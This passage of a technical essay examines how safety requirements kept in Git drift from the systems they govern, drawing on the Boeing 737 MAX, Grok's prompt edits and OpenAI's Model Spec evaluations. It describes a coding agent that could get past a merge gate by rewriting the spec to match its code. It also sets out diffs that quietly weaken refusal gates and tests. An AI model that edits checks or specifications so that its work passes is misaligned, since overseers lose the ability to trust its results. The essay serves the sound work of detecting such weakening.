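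A team can now change a requirement, the code and the test in one commit, and reviewers can check the requirement with the tool they use for code. Knauss and colleagues also expect Git's merge conflicts to reveal conflicting requirements, because Git reports a conflict when two teams change the same line. This works only if the contradictory changes are in the same place. One team could require an assistant to answer all questions from chemistry teachers, and another could require it to refuse questions about precursors. If the two requirements are in different files, Git will merge both without a warning.

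The T-Reqs paper is a short experience report, and two of its seven authors work at Ericsson. It gives no figures on whether the requirements or the trace links improved. Developers in the department saw little direct benefit from maintaining trace links, so the links did not become part of their ordinary work. The paper is not about safety, but safety teams probably have the same difficulty with tracing.

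RTEMS, an open-source real-time operating system used in spacecraft, has to meet stricter demands. RTEMS's *Traceability of Specification Items* cites a European space standard that obliges engineers to keep requirements under configuration management and be able to trace them in both directions. To meet these demands, the project stores specification items in Git with a special commit procedure. A commit may change only one item, and its message may include a line such as "Approved-by:" to record an agreement. A server hook can reject commits that break these rules.

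With one item per commit, each approval covers one decision, and nobody can hide a lowered limit in a commit that also rewords forty other requirements. But related changes have to be committed separately, so if a requirement and its test are both specification items, they will disagree in some version in the history. The approval line is also ordinary text that anyone can type. A hook can confirm that the line is there, but confirming that the named person approved the change requires a signature or a review system.

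RTEMS says the procedure "should be established", which is evidence of what the project intends. The *Safety Requirements Management* pages of Zephyr, another open-source real-time operating system, are also evidence of intent. They cover how developers create, verify and control requirements. Finding out how closely either project follows its procedures would require going through the commits.

### The safety case as part of the build

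A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the AI assistant, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public does not noticeably raise the risk of a chemical attack. One supporting claim would be that the assistant does not give out workable instructions, and the evidence for that would include the results of TEST-031.

Safety cases are usually long documents that engineers update by hand. *Safety Factories* (Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025), a short manifesto by engineers from the certification, car software and safety-tool industries, argues that manual updates cannot keep up with software that changes daily. It describes safety tools that each store data in their own format, so experts spend their time copying information between tools and checking that the copies agree. Assessors receive documents but have no access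 to the development system.

The manifesto's remedy is to treat safety work as programmers treat code. Hazard analyses, requirements and the safety case go into the same repository as the software, in a machine-readable format, and each fact is stored only once. The safety case records which evidence supports which claim, so engineers can use it for impact analysis. Cârlan and colleagues want the links to be detailed enough to catch everything a change affects, but coarse enough to avoid too many false alarms. They do not explain how to find that level of detail.

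The server runs a "safety build" alongside each ordinary build to check that the safety case still matches the software. The safety build succeeds only if the safety case is "closed", meaning that sufficient evidence supports every claim. Switching the assistant to a newer model would reopen the claim about instructions, because the test results in the repository are for the old model. The build would fail until the server reran TEST-031.

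This would be a clear improvement on a document that still cites last year's test results. But a program can only check that evidence exists and is recent, and that the test passed. A person has to judge whether two hundred requests are sufficient evidence, and the build will then apply that judgement every day until somebody reconsiders it.

The manifesto reports no trial of the idea. Its authors are experimenting with some of the principles in a research tool called FASTEN, and one author's employer is developing a similar commercial platform.

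### What may be released while the safety case has gaps

Cârlan and colleagues accept that a safety case will often be incomplete during development. They call such a safety case "eventually consistent", a database engineering term for copies of data that may disagree for a while but will match once updates stop. If a check fails because of something the team cannot know yet, the team puts the failed check on a temporary whitelist. The safety build is then not green, but work continues and everyone can see the gap.

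The comparison with databases is slightly too favorable to safety cases. Database software passes along missing updates automatically, but a gap in a safety case closes only when somebody runs the missing test or repairs the argument. If changes arrive faster than people can close the gaps, the safety case may never become consistent.

Cârlan and colleagues do not specify what a company may release in the meantime, though their definition of a successful build suggests that no release is allowed. They also point out that in railways and aerospace an independent assessment has to precede every software release, so an outsider would ask about each gap. A company that updates an AI assistant every week may have no such assessor, and a whitelist meant for development could easily carry over into releases.

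A workable rule would treat merging and releasing differently. If the results for the new model are missing, developers can still merge the change and try the model on a server that the public cannot reach, but the public release has to wait. A gap is tolerable in a release if the argument for that release does not depend on the missing piece. For example, a team that has not yet tested spoken requests can release the text version with voice input switched off. To apply this rule, the team has to record which claim each whitelisted check supports, who is responsible for it and when the exception expires, because an exception with no expiry date is in effect permanent.

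*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for recording defeaters. A defeater is anything that would undermine a claim in a safety case. For example, unexpected turbulence higher up would undermine the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The researchers reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things a team should record about each defeater, including the version in which someone found it, the reasons for acting on it or dismissing it, the remaining risk, and the events that should prompt another look. They tried the cards on two case studies of their own but have not yet studied other users, so it is unclear whether a busy team would keep the cards up to date.

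### The argument for the practice

The case for keeping safety requirements in a repository can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The repository records every change to a requirement or its checks.
2. Someone competent reviews every change.
3. Automated checks enforce the requirement.
4. Therefore, nobody can weaken a requirement unnoticed.

The first premise fails if people can rewrite the history, and the second fails if reviewers approve routine-looking edits without checking them carefully. Trace links appear to support the third. When a report shows that all 300 requirements have a linked test, readers may naturally conclude that the tests enforce all 300.

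But a link checker only establishes that the links exist. When a Doorstop item refers to a piece of code, the tool confirms that the name appears somewhere in the repository. The following Python function would satisfy it:

```
def test_refuses_nerve_agent_requests():
    pass
```

The word `pass` tells Python to do nothing. The test's name exists, so the reference to it is valid, and every run of the test is a vacuous pass. If a developer wrote this as a placeholder and forgot about it, the report would list SR-014 as covered from then on.

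Counting links does not help much either. In Doorstop's own requirements, the item requiring unique and permanent identifiers has five child links. Their prefixes suggest that one leads to a low-level test and the other four to parts of a tutorial.

A team that wants to rely on the third premise has several separate things to establish:

| Question about SR-014 | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a test link to it? | The link checker |
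| Does the code that the test names exist? | A search of the repository |
| Did the test run and pass on this version? | The CI server's log |
| Can the test fail at all? | A stored reply with forbidden instructions, which the test must catch |
| Does the test cover everything that SR-014 forbids? | A person who compares the two |

Programs can check the first four questions fairly easily. The last question matters most for safety, and people have to ask it again whenever either side of a link changes. Suspect links are useful because they mark where this has happened.

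### When the check is a proof

Replacing tests with mathematical proof might avoid the problem. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system that comes close to doing this for C libraries. A language model writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. The model then writes a proof that the code fulfils the contract, and a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verifies every step. The result is a machine-checked assurance case that links the code to its contracts and the contracts to the library's requirements.

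Accord proved that 259 functions in seven test cases, some of them from an industrial cryptography library, are free of memory errors, subject to stated assumptions. In two of the cases, it also proved that the code computes the right results. These guarantees are much stronger than a test suite's because a proof covers every input the contract allows.

A proof can still be correct when the contract is too weak. The paper's example is a function that adds a number to the front of a list. The first version of its contract requires only that some list exist afterwards, so a function that threw away the old contents would also satisfy it. The revised contract requires the list to contain the new number followed by everything that was there before. The proof checker accepts both versions, but only the second matches what people want from the function.

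Accord adds a further risk because, when a proof fails, it may revise the contract as well as the proof. In one example, a function that counts the entries in a list could overflow on a list that was too long, so the revised contract requires callers to supply lists short enough to count. That restriction is sensible, but every such restriction narrows what the proof guarantees, and a system that keeps revising until the proof succeeds could narrow it too far.

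Li and colleagues therefore leave one step to people, who judge whether the contracts match the requirements. They estimate that this took between ten minutes and eight hours per case. In one cryptographic module, a reviewer investigating a rule about the order in which programs may call the functions found that the code could read beyond the end of its memory. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

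For the nerve-agent rule, proof is not yet an option. Nobody has a formal definition of "workable instructions" that a proof checker could use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change to the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software is a good test of what trace links can do. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

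KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the figures in its report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° per activation, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° in the nose-down direction. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing decided to raise the limit to 2.5° at low speeds, while the limit at high speeds stayed close to 0.6°. With the new limit, two activations were enough to move the stabiliser to its maximum if the pilots did not correct them.

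Contrary to a common claim, Boeing did reassess the hazard after this change. In 2012 it had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four levels. After the change it reviewed this rating and kept it, reasoning that high speed was the more dangerous condition and that the limit there had hardly changed. But it did not update a separate document, the safety assessment of the stabiliser system. KNKT concludes that, as a result, flight-control specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may not have known about the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found the same pattern. It reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the system safety and hazard assessments "were not consistently updated" as MCAS evolved, and that the fragmented documentation made compliance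 hard to judge.

The Indonesian report contradicts itself on whether Boeing tried the new 2.5° limit in a simulator. One passage relays Boeing's account of a low-speed test at full authority, with a rating of "minor", but the report's own analysis concludes that no simulation reached 2.5°. A repository that linked the rating to a dated simulator run would probably have settled the question in minutes.

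If Boeing had stored the 0.6° limit as an item, with links to it from the hazard rating and the stabiliser assessment, changing the number to 2.5° would have made both links suspect. The engineers who reviewed the hazard rating would have cleared the first. The second would have stayed on the list, and a safety build would have failed until somebody updated the assessment or recorded a reason for leaving it alone. Suspect links are good at catching this kind of omission, which a diff of the stabiliser assessment could not have revealed because nobody had edited the document.

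A link from the pilots' manual might also have helped. The FAA approved the removal of MCAS from the manuals shortly after the change, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on an investigation by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The official who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change, though FAA flight-test staff knew about it.

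All this works only if people have created the links and the regulator can see them. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found several cases in which Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did not pass on safety information because no rule required them to. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, according to the inspector general's 2021 report, quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. A suspect link in Boeing's repository would not have helped with either problem.

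It also would not have corrected the engineers' reasoning. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement of the stabiliser. On the first accident flight, the first officer reversed only part of each movement, and the force needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds. The regulations allow 75 pounds for short periods. Anyone who reviewed a suspect link in 2016 would probably have made the same assumption and cleared the link. The assumption followed FAA guidance, so a link checker would have found a reputable source for it and raised no warning.

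The "major" rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. According to KNKT, a failure rated "major" may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and one rated "hazardous", the next level up, at most once in 10 million. From the single failure on the 737 MAX, the investigators estimated a rate of about one per million hours. The rate was lower on older 737s, which had 25 false stall warnings, mostly caused by these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. At either rate, the design with one sensor would have passed an automatic gate set to the limit for "major".

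## When the specification and the system disagree

After Boeing raised the MCAS limit, its safety assessment of the stabiliser still described the old design. This is an example of spec drift, a growing disagreement between a specification and the system it describes. The remedy depends on how the disagreement arose. Sometimes the system has gone wrong and needs repair, and sometimes only the document is out of date.

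### Three forms of drift

Agarwal and colleagues, who collected the specification files that developers write for coding agents, describe two forms of drift. In their example, the spec says a website should log users out after 30 minutes, but the code waits 60. If the agent wrote 60 when it was supposed to follow the spec, this is implementation drift, in which the code departs from a specification that people still intend. If somebody later decided that 60 minutes was better and changed the code but not the spec, this is spec decay, in which the specification no longer describes the intended behaviour.

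In a third form, configuration drift, the file in the repository differs from what is running in production. For example, an engineer dealing with a fault at night might change a setting on the live server and forget to copy the change back to the repository.

Suppose the website is a hospital's prescribing system, and the timeout exists so that nobody can order drugs from a terminal that a doctor has walked away from. The three forms then look like this, in minutes:

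| Form | Spec | Code in the repository | Running system | What people intend | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation drift | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | The code |
| Spec decay | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | The spec |
| Configuration drift | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | The running system |

The first two rows differ only in which limit people intend, and no file records that. A check that compares the spec with the code finds 30 and 60 in both cases and fails with the same message. If the hospital always trusts the spec, it will sometimes bring back a limit it had good reason to change, but if it always trusts the code, it will sometimes turn a programming mistake into policy. In the third row, the same check compares 30 with 30 and passes because it doesn't read the limit on the live server.

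The version history often helps. A commit that changes 30 to 60 with the message "ward staff keep losing half-written prescriptions" points to spec decay. If the code has contained 60 since its first commit, whose message was "add login", the history doesn't help much, and somebody has to ask the people responsible for the limit.

In the study, how participants responded to drift depended on what they blamed for it. Those who saw agents depart from a spec tended to blame their own instructions or the model, and added more explicit rules to their instruction files. Those who saw specs go stale blamed the specs, and wrote less in them or linked them together. Some participants built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent, but these were expensive and unreliable. One participant's verification command worked about half the time.

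### How far specifications fall behind

The same study is the largest source of evidence on how people maintain these files. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built a tool for this way of working, and analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments. They also drew on their collection of 470,795 spec files and a separate set from Amazon's Kiro. Because much of this material came from homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments, they kept only public projects with a recognisable tool, an open-source licence, at least ten GitHub stars and at least ten commits that touched a spec. This left 266 repositories with 36,890 spec files.

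In this sample, 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that commit counts cannot show whether specs have gone out of date. Their histories do not follow renames, so a renamed file loses its earlier commits. Developers can also squash several edits into one commit, and a recorded edit may only fix a typo. To find outdated specs, a researcher would have to check whether the system's behaviour changed while the spec stayed the same.

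The sample also contains many files that nobody is supposed to update. The most common tool, OpenSpec, keeps one lasting spec for each part of a system. It also writes a separate file for each change and archives that file when the work is done. The sample has 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 lasting specs. About 95% of the archived files have a single commit, and these make up roughly three-fifths of all single-commit files. Of the lasting specs, which are supposed to stay current, 47% have a single commit. That figure is more relevant to drift, although a spec with one commit may still be accurate if the behaviour it describes has never changed.

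The figures on authorship and review are harder to explain away. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person has ever edited a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 review comments on lines in a spec, and 210 of the 266 repositories have no such comments. People mostly replied in existing discussions and started new ones only 112 times, in 31 repositories.

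The interviews suggest that a lot of review never happened, although some must have taken place in meetings or chat, where the researchers could not see it. Most of the participants who used these tools read specs only in part or had other agents review them, and those who read every spec in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specs together. If an agent guessed the number 60 in a hospital's spec and the spec's author skimmed the draft, the code will match the spec and no check for drift will find the error.

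In a wider set of 5,979 pull requests from 581 repositories, 81.2% changed a spec and code together. This figure doesn't show how often code changes without its spec, because the researchers collected only pull requests that touched a spec. The set therefore excludes the kind of change that causes decay, such as a pull request that changes the timeout in the code and leaves the spec alone. The interviews suggest that such changes are fairly common. One participant said that when a production system needs an urgent fix, there is no time to go through the specification process.

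A spec can go out of date in ways that don't affect users. The study, which used a language model as the judge, estimates that 77.6% of the specs describe how to build the software as well as what it should do, and that three-quarters of those contain details such as function and file names. When a programmer renames a function, a spec that uses the old name becomes wrong. Even trivial errors like this are a problem if the same file contains a safety requirement, because readers who keep finding them may stop taking the file seriously.

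Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, avoided the limits of commit counts by comparing text with code directly. They took CLAUDE.md and similar instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects and checked path claims, which name a file or folder where something is kept, and dependency rules, which restrict which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries.

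The path claims were mostly accurate. A program could not find the named path for 5.3% of 41,090 claims, but many of these were examples or claims the program had misread. After a review by hand, the researchers estimated the real error rate at about 2.2%. When developers made claims wrong by moving or removing code, they corrected or deleted 61% of them before the study ended, usually in the same commit. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days. The researchers could follow each claim for a median of only 1.7 months, so these results are little evidence of the state of a two-year-old file.

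Dependency rules did much worse. Of 184 rules that a program could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day somebody wrote them. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers sampled 40 rules that had passed and found five with a violation the program had missed. Only four rules held at first and seemed to break later. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

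These rules had never been true, so strictly speaking they had not drifted. Some described a plan. One project banned a library that it was "actively removing", and the number of places that used it fell from 132 to 74 during the study. Another project banned a library from its business code but used it in 107 places at both the start and the end of the study.

Safety requirements, like dependency rules, usually specify what must not happen, so the 18% is the more worrying result for safety teams. Neither study examined safety requirements separately, and teams may take more care with them. As an easy improvement, Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the present exceptions and the direction of change. A new rule on session timeouts could then list the two old wards where the limit is still 60 minutes, so that readers would not assume every terminal was safe.

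### Blocking a merge until the two agree

If people forget to update specs, CI could block their merges until they do. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a check of this kind. Each part of the system has one spec file, divided into a contract, which describes what other parts can rely on, and a design, which covers the internals. On each commit, a program uses the spec files to build an intent map of the system's parts and their allowed connections. It also uses the source code to build an evidence map of the connections that exist.

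Four kinds of difference block the merge:

- a source file that belongs to no spec
- a connection that no spec declares
- code that uses another part's internal files instead of its contract
- a connection to a part that has no contract

In the hospital's system, the gate would stop a developer who connected the login page directly to the prescription database without declaring the connection. If a project had run such a gate from the start, somebody would have noticed when it wrote a rule about its own internal connections and broke it the same day.

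The gate would not catch the wrong timeout. Both maps look the same whether sessions last 30 minutes or 60, because they record connections and not numbers. If the contract mentions the limit and no test covers it, the developer gets a warning and can merge anyway. If a test does cover the limit, an ordinary CI run would fail with or without the gate. Grabowski writes that the design makes drift a "structural impossibility", but this is true at most of drift in the system's structure. The paper contains a worked example but no measurements of how much drift the gate catches.

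In this design, the agent that writes the code also updates the spec in the same commit, so it can get a blocked commit through by changing the spec to fit the code. To guard against this, Grabowski requires a person to approve any change that breaks a contract. An agent may add to a contract before a person reviews the addition, and it may change the internal design without human review. The 30-minute limit is therefore protected only if someone put it in the contract instead of treating it as an internal detail, and that person may have made the choice months earlier without thinking about unattended terminals.

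### Grok's published prompts

The gate described above compares two sets of files in a repository, so it cannot detect configuration drift. The best-known case in AI concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before each conversation. A company can change its system prompt for every user in minutes, without retraining the model.

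In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reverted the change when people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI lets users read its prompts. That openness helped people find the edit quickly, but a single employee had still been able to change what Grok told everyone, and people found the edit only after it had gone live.

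A similar incident occurred in May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit that had bypassed its review process. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could examine every change.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. In its explanation, xAI quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction does not appear anywhere in the history of the public repository of Grok's prompts. Git had worked correctly, but nobody had committed the instruction to the repository.

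Anyone who consulted the repository that week would have read a prompt that differed from the live one. This is arguably worse than having no public prompt, because an outsider who found nothing alarming in the file could reasonably have concluded that the prompt had not caused the problem.

It is less clear whether the July text was another unauthorised edit. Chan says it was in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, while Willison criticises xAI for publishing its prompts by hand. Chan adds that xAI's August 2025 risk management framework described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt.

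Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Nobody could then forget to copy the prompt over, but the public would still see a bad prompt only once it was live. A stricter arrangement makes the live system load its prompt only from the repository. Anyone editing the prompt must then commit the change before it takes effect, and the company can require a review of each commit.

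With either arrangement, outsiders have to trust the company's account of what its servers do. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation to reduce this need for trust. Roughly, a chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the prompt in use and signs it with a key that the company cannot copy. Anyone can then compare that fingerprint with the published file's. Chan notes that attestation might slow the system down. It would also prove only that the two prompts match, so the published prompt could still be bad.

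Live settings can also be changed by accident. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two of its settings, and unintentionally did the same at a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The mistake affected quality more than safety, but a filter's threshold could be changed in the same way. A daily comparison of live settings with the approved file would have caught the mistake on the first day if the error was only on the servers, but not if somebody had typed the wrong number into the approved file.

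### OpenAI's Model Spec

Drift is easier to find in a prompt or a timeout than in a trained model, because a person can read the live value and compare it with the one in the file. A language model's behaviour, such as how it responds to a question about nerve agents, comes from training rather than from a line of code, so the only practical way to compare it with a specification is to ask the model questions and judge the answers.

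The Model Spec adds a second difficulty because OpenAI deliberately writes parts of it before its models follow them. The October 2025 edition states that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, but this notice covers the whole document. A user who finds ChatGPT breaking a particular clause therefore cannot tell why. OpenAI may plan to train the behaviour later, in which case nothing has gone wrong, but training may also have failed (implementation drift), or OpenAI may have changed its mind and not yet edited the text (spec decay). A status for each clause, like the `approved` field in the record for SR-014, would settle many such cases. It would be most useful for the hard rules on weapons and other serious harms, which readers probably assume are already in force.

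When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as "a serious bug" and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the behaviour can be quick if an older version of the model is available. In June 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was only meant to improve the length of responses.

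To find mismatches in the first place, OpenAI uses Model Spec Evals, the suite of 596 test prompts described earlier. In the results from March 2026, Guo and Wolfe give these overall rates of compliance:

| Model | Responses that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from 72% to the high 80s is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from changes in the Spec. Guo and Wolfe scored every model against a recent version, so GPT-4o lost points for breaking rules that OpenAI had not yet written when it trained the model. They acknowledge this and argue that most sections also show a real improvement. The widest gap between the best and worst models, almost 30 points, is in the section on doing good work, which has little to do with safety. A fairer test of drift would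 score each model against the version of the Spec current at its release. The public repository makes this possible for recent models, though somebody would have to adapt the test prompts to each version.

The drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking is harder to interpret. With 596 prompts, a two-point gap can easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so it graded its own answers. The researchers checked the rubrics against human-labelled responses and reviewed any disagreements by hand. This makes gross errors unlikely, but the grades could still be slightly biased toward answers in the grader's own style.

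For a single clause, the suite can detect only large failures. Suppose a model breaks a clause in one in ten relevant requests, and the suite has three prompts for that clause. The model has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of passing all three. Guo and Wolfe say the suite gives a "low-resolution view" and rely on other tests for specific dangers. The suite also leaves out images and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI measures those internally.

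The rubrics can help show whether the text or the model is at fault. The grader reads each prompt's rubric along with the Model Spec, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough. If the grader reaches the intended verdict only with the rubric's help, the text is probably at fault, because a capable reader has misunderstood it. If the grader reaches the right verdict from the Spec alone and the model under test still fails, the fault is more likely in the model's behaviour. Guo and Wolfe mention this use of rubrics but leave it for future work.

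### Correction or retreat

Editing the specification removes a mismatch as completely as repairing the system does. The same diff can either correct a requirement that was wrong about what is needed for safety or weaken a correct one that the system failed to meet.

A useful test of any such edit is whether the team would have made it if the system had obeyed the old text. Suppose the hospital learns that doctors on long ward rounds lose half-written prescriptions after 30 minutes and sometimes enter the wrong dose when they start again. That would be a reason to reconsider the limit even if the software had enforced it perfectly. The hospital could move to 60 minutes and lock the screen whenever a doctor's badge leaves the room, which would still protect unattended terminals. But if the only new fact is that the software has been using 60 and a test has started to fail, changing the spec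 to 60 weakens the requirement just to match the software.

The question does not settle every case, because people can learn something from a failure. The hospital might discover that the timeout had been 60 minutes for six months and that nobody had misused a terminal. This is weak evidence that the original limit was too strict, since misuse may be rare enough that six months without it would be likely anyway. The hospital should reassess the hazard, decide on the limit again, and record that the discovery prompted the decision.

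Engineers often resolve the disagreement by editing the specification. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study of programs that broke their own architectural rules. Fewer than half of the violations were gone four months after detection, and the architects often changed the architectural model instead of the code. Some of those changes were no doubt sensible, since a rule about program structure may have been a bad idea.

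One edit to the Model Spec looks like a plain correction. In August 2026, OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models that did not work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's March article had given an example of guidance that newer models no longer needed. The Spec had advised earlier models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. Removing such advice does not change the aim, which is a correct answer. It still carries a small risk, because a later model that loses the habit will not be breaking any clause, and a test suite built from the clauses may not detect the change. A team that deletes a safety rule because the system now follows it anyway should keep the test for that rule.

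A change from September 2025 is more difficult to classify. OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model provides whatever part of an answer is safe. If a student asked how nerve agents affect the body and how people make them, the model might have refused under the old style, but now it could explain the effects and leave out the chemistry. This weakens a rule like SR-014, which requires refusal, because it allows replies that the rule used to forbid. It doesn't change the written constraint behind the rule, that the assistant must not give out workable instructions. The edit is a correction if the new style releases no more dangerous detail than the old one did, and only tests of the model's answers can establish that.

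Most of the other updates in the release notes between September 2025 and August 2026 add protections or clarify existing text. They include rules for teenage users, for people who show signs of delusion, and for agents that take irreversible actions. From these notes, OpenAI does not seem to be weakening its safety requirements. But the notes are OpenAI's own summaries, and a change described as a clarification can add a new permission. In October 2025 the company "clarified" that a model may sometimes treat the output of a tool, such as a web page it has fetched, as carrying implicit authority. OpenAI may always have meant this, but a reader concerned about hostile web pages would want to compare the old and new text.

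Chan wants developers to report regularly on how well their models follow their specifications, because otherwise a company could respond to public criticism by changing only the document. But Chan recognises that a company under pressure to show good results may make its specification vaguer or leave out the behaviours it expects its models to get wrong.

Deleting the clauses a model violates is tempting because it raises the model's score. GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87% corresponds to about 519 passes out of 596 prompts. If OpenAI deleted the clauses behind 30 of the failures, the score would rise to 519 out of 566, or nearly 92%, without any change in the model's behaviour. A company can guard against this by running the previous version's tests on each new model for a while and publishing both scores. If the score rises on the new tests but stays flat on the old ones, the improvement came from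 the change in the specification.

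## How routine commits lower a requirement

Most edits that lower a requirement are small. An engineer changes one number or adds one line to a list, gives a sensible reason, and gets approval the same day. Deleting every clause that a model violates is a cruder method, because anyone who compares the two versions will see that paragraphs are missing.

### When one version is weaker than another

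A requirement and its check both divide cases into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The cases might be an assistant's answers, pods on a cluster or whole releases. Version B of either is weaker than version A if it accepts everything A accepts and at least one more case. For example, if a gate's minimum refusal rate drops from 99% to 98.5%, every release that passed before still passes, and so does one that scores 98.7%.

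The definition covers everything a version would accept, including cases that don't exist yet, so adding a registry to the trusted list weakens the registry rule before anyone has used an image from it. A change that weakens a rule in this sense may or may not be wise. For example, fixing the false rejection in the *Allowed Images* policy would weaken the check but also make it more accurate.

The requirement and its test need separate comparisons because one can change without the other. When the chemist added precursors to SR-014, the requirement became stronger but the test did not change. If somebody later adds precursor requests to the test and somebody else removes them because they run slowly, the test becomes weaker while the requirement stays the same.

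Many edits loosen one part of a requirement and tighten another. The hospital's possible move from a 30-minute timeout to a 60-minute one with a badge lock is an example. A system with a 60-minute timeout and a badge lock meets only the new version, while one with a 30-minute timeout and no badge lock meets only the old one. Neither version is weaker than the other, but the change still contains a weakening because the new version allows a system that the old one did not allow. Somebody has to judge whether the badge lock makes up for the longer timeout, and that depends on how people misuse unattended terminals, which nobody can learn by comparing the two texts.

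A weakening is silent if a team merges it without anyone deciding on safety grounds that it is acceptable, even if the commit is fully documented. Suppose an engineer lowers the refusal threshold with the message "gate too flaky, lower to 98.5", and two colleagues approve the change as a repair to the build. The weakening is silent because nobody considered what the additional failures could lead to. If the safety lead had agreed to the same number in a meeting after rechecking the hazard analysis, the weakening would not be silent, and a commit message that said only "update config" would be a record-keeping problem.

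### Seven small edits

Suppose that the company has a second gate, which sends the assistant 1,000 stored requests about dangerous chemistry and requires it to refuse at least 99% of them. Some of the requests are borderline, so the gate tolerates a few answers. The plainest way to weaken it is to move the threshold:

```
- min_refusal_rate: 0.990
+ min_refusal_rate: 0.985
```

A reviewer can easily see that the number fell. A weakened requirement is less obvious in a setting such as `max_harm_score`, where a higher number means a looser limit.

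An engineer can also leave the threshold alone and narrow the scope of the gate, perhaps because the image tests keep timing out:

```
- request_types: [text, voice, image]
+ request_types: [text, voice]
```

The gate still demands 99%, and a report that gives only the percentage will look the same as last month's.

A waiver is a recorded exception that lets a named case break a rule. This one exempts an image from the registry rule:

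```
  exempt_images:
+   - docker.io/someone/logger:2.0
```

A waiver permits more when it names the case less precisely. If the engineer had written `docker.io/someone/*`, the waiver would cover every image that account ever publishes.

Turning a block into a warning leaves the rule itself untouched:

```
- on_violation: deny
+ on_violation: warn
```

As with Kyverno's "audit" setting, pods that break the rule now start anyway. A team might make this change for an hour to get an urgent repair out, and then somebody has to remember to reverse it.

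Tests can be loosened in the same way as thresholds. In the original nerve-agent test, which tolerated no usable answers at all, the edit might be:

```
- assert usable_answers == 0
+ assert usable_answers <= 2
```

Deleting the test, or marking it to be skipped, goes further, since the check then accepts everything.

An edit to a glossary can change a requirement that nobody has touched. The original safety constraint forbids "workable instructions", so its meaning depends on how the company defines them:

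```
- workable instructions: any detail that removes an obstacle for the user
+ workable instructions: a complete procedure that the user could follow
```

Under the new definition, the assistant may supply a single missing step. A tool that checks for suspect links will flag the change only if the definition is a separate item linked to the requirements that use it.

The last route is an upgrade to software that somebody else maintains:

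```
- content-filter==3.4
+ content-filter==4.0
```

Suppose version 3.4 of a safety filter blocks an answer when it estimates at least a 60% chance that the answer is dangerous, and version 4.0 raises that threshold to 80%. A company that never set its own threshold gets the new default when it upgrades. The diff contains nothing about safety, and many projects let a bot propose such upgrades.

In all seven examples, the written requirement stays the same. If the safety lead were the code owner of only the requirements file, and the glossary were a separate file, GitHub would not request her approval for any of these changes.

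### Five commits of half a point

A series of such edits can move a requirement a long way. Here the second gate falls from 99% to 96.5% in five commits over a year:

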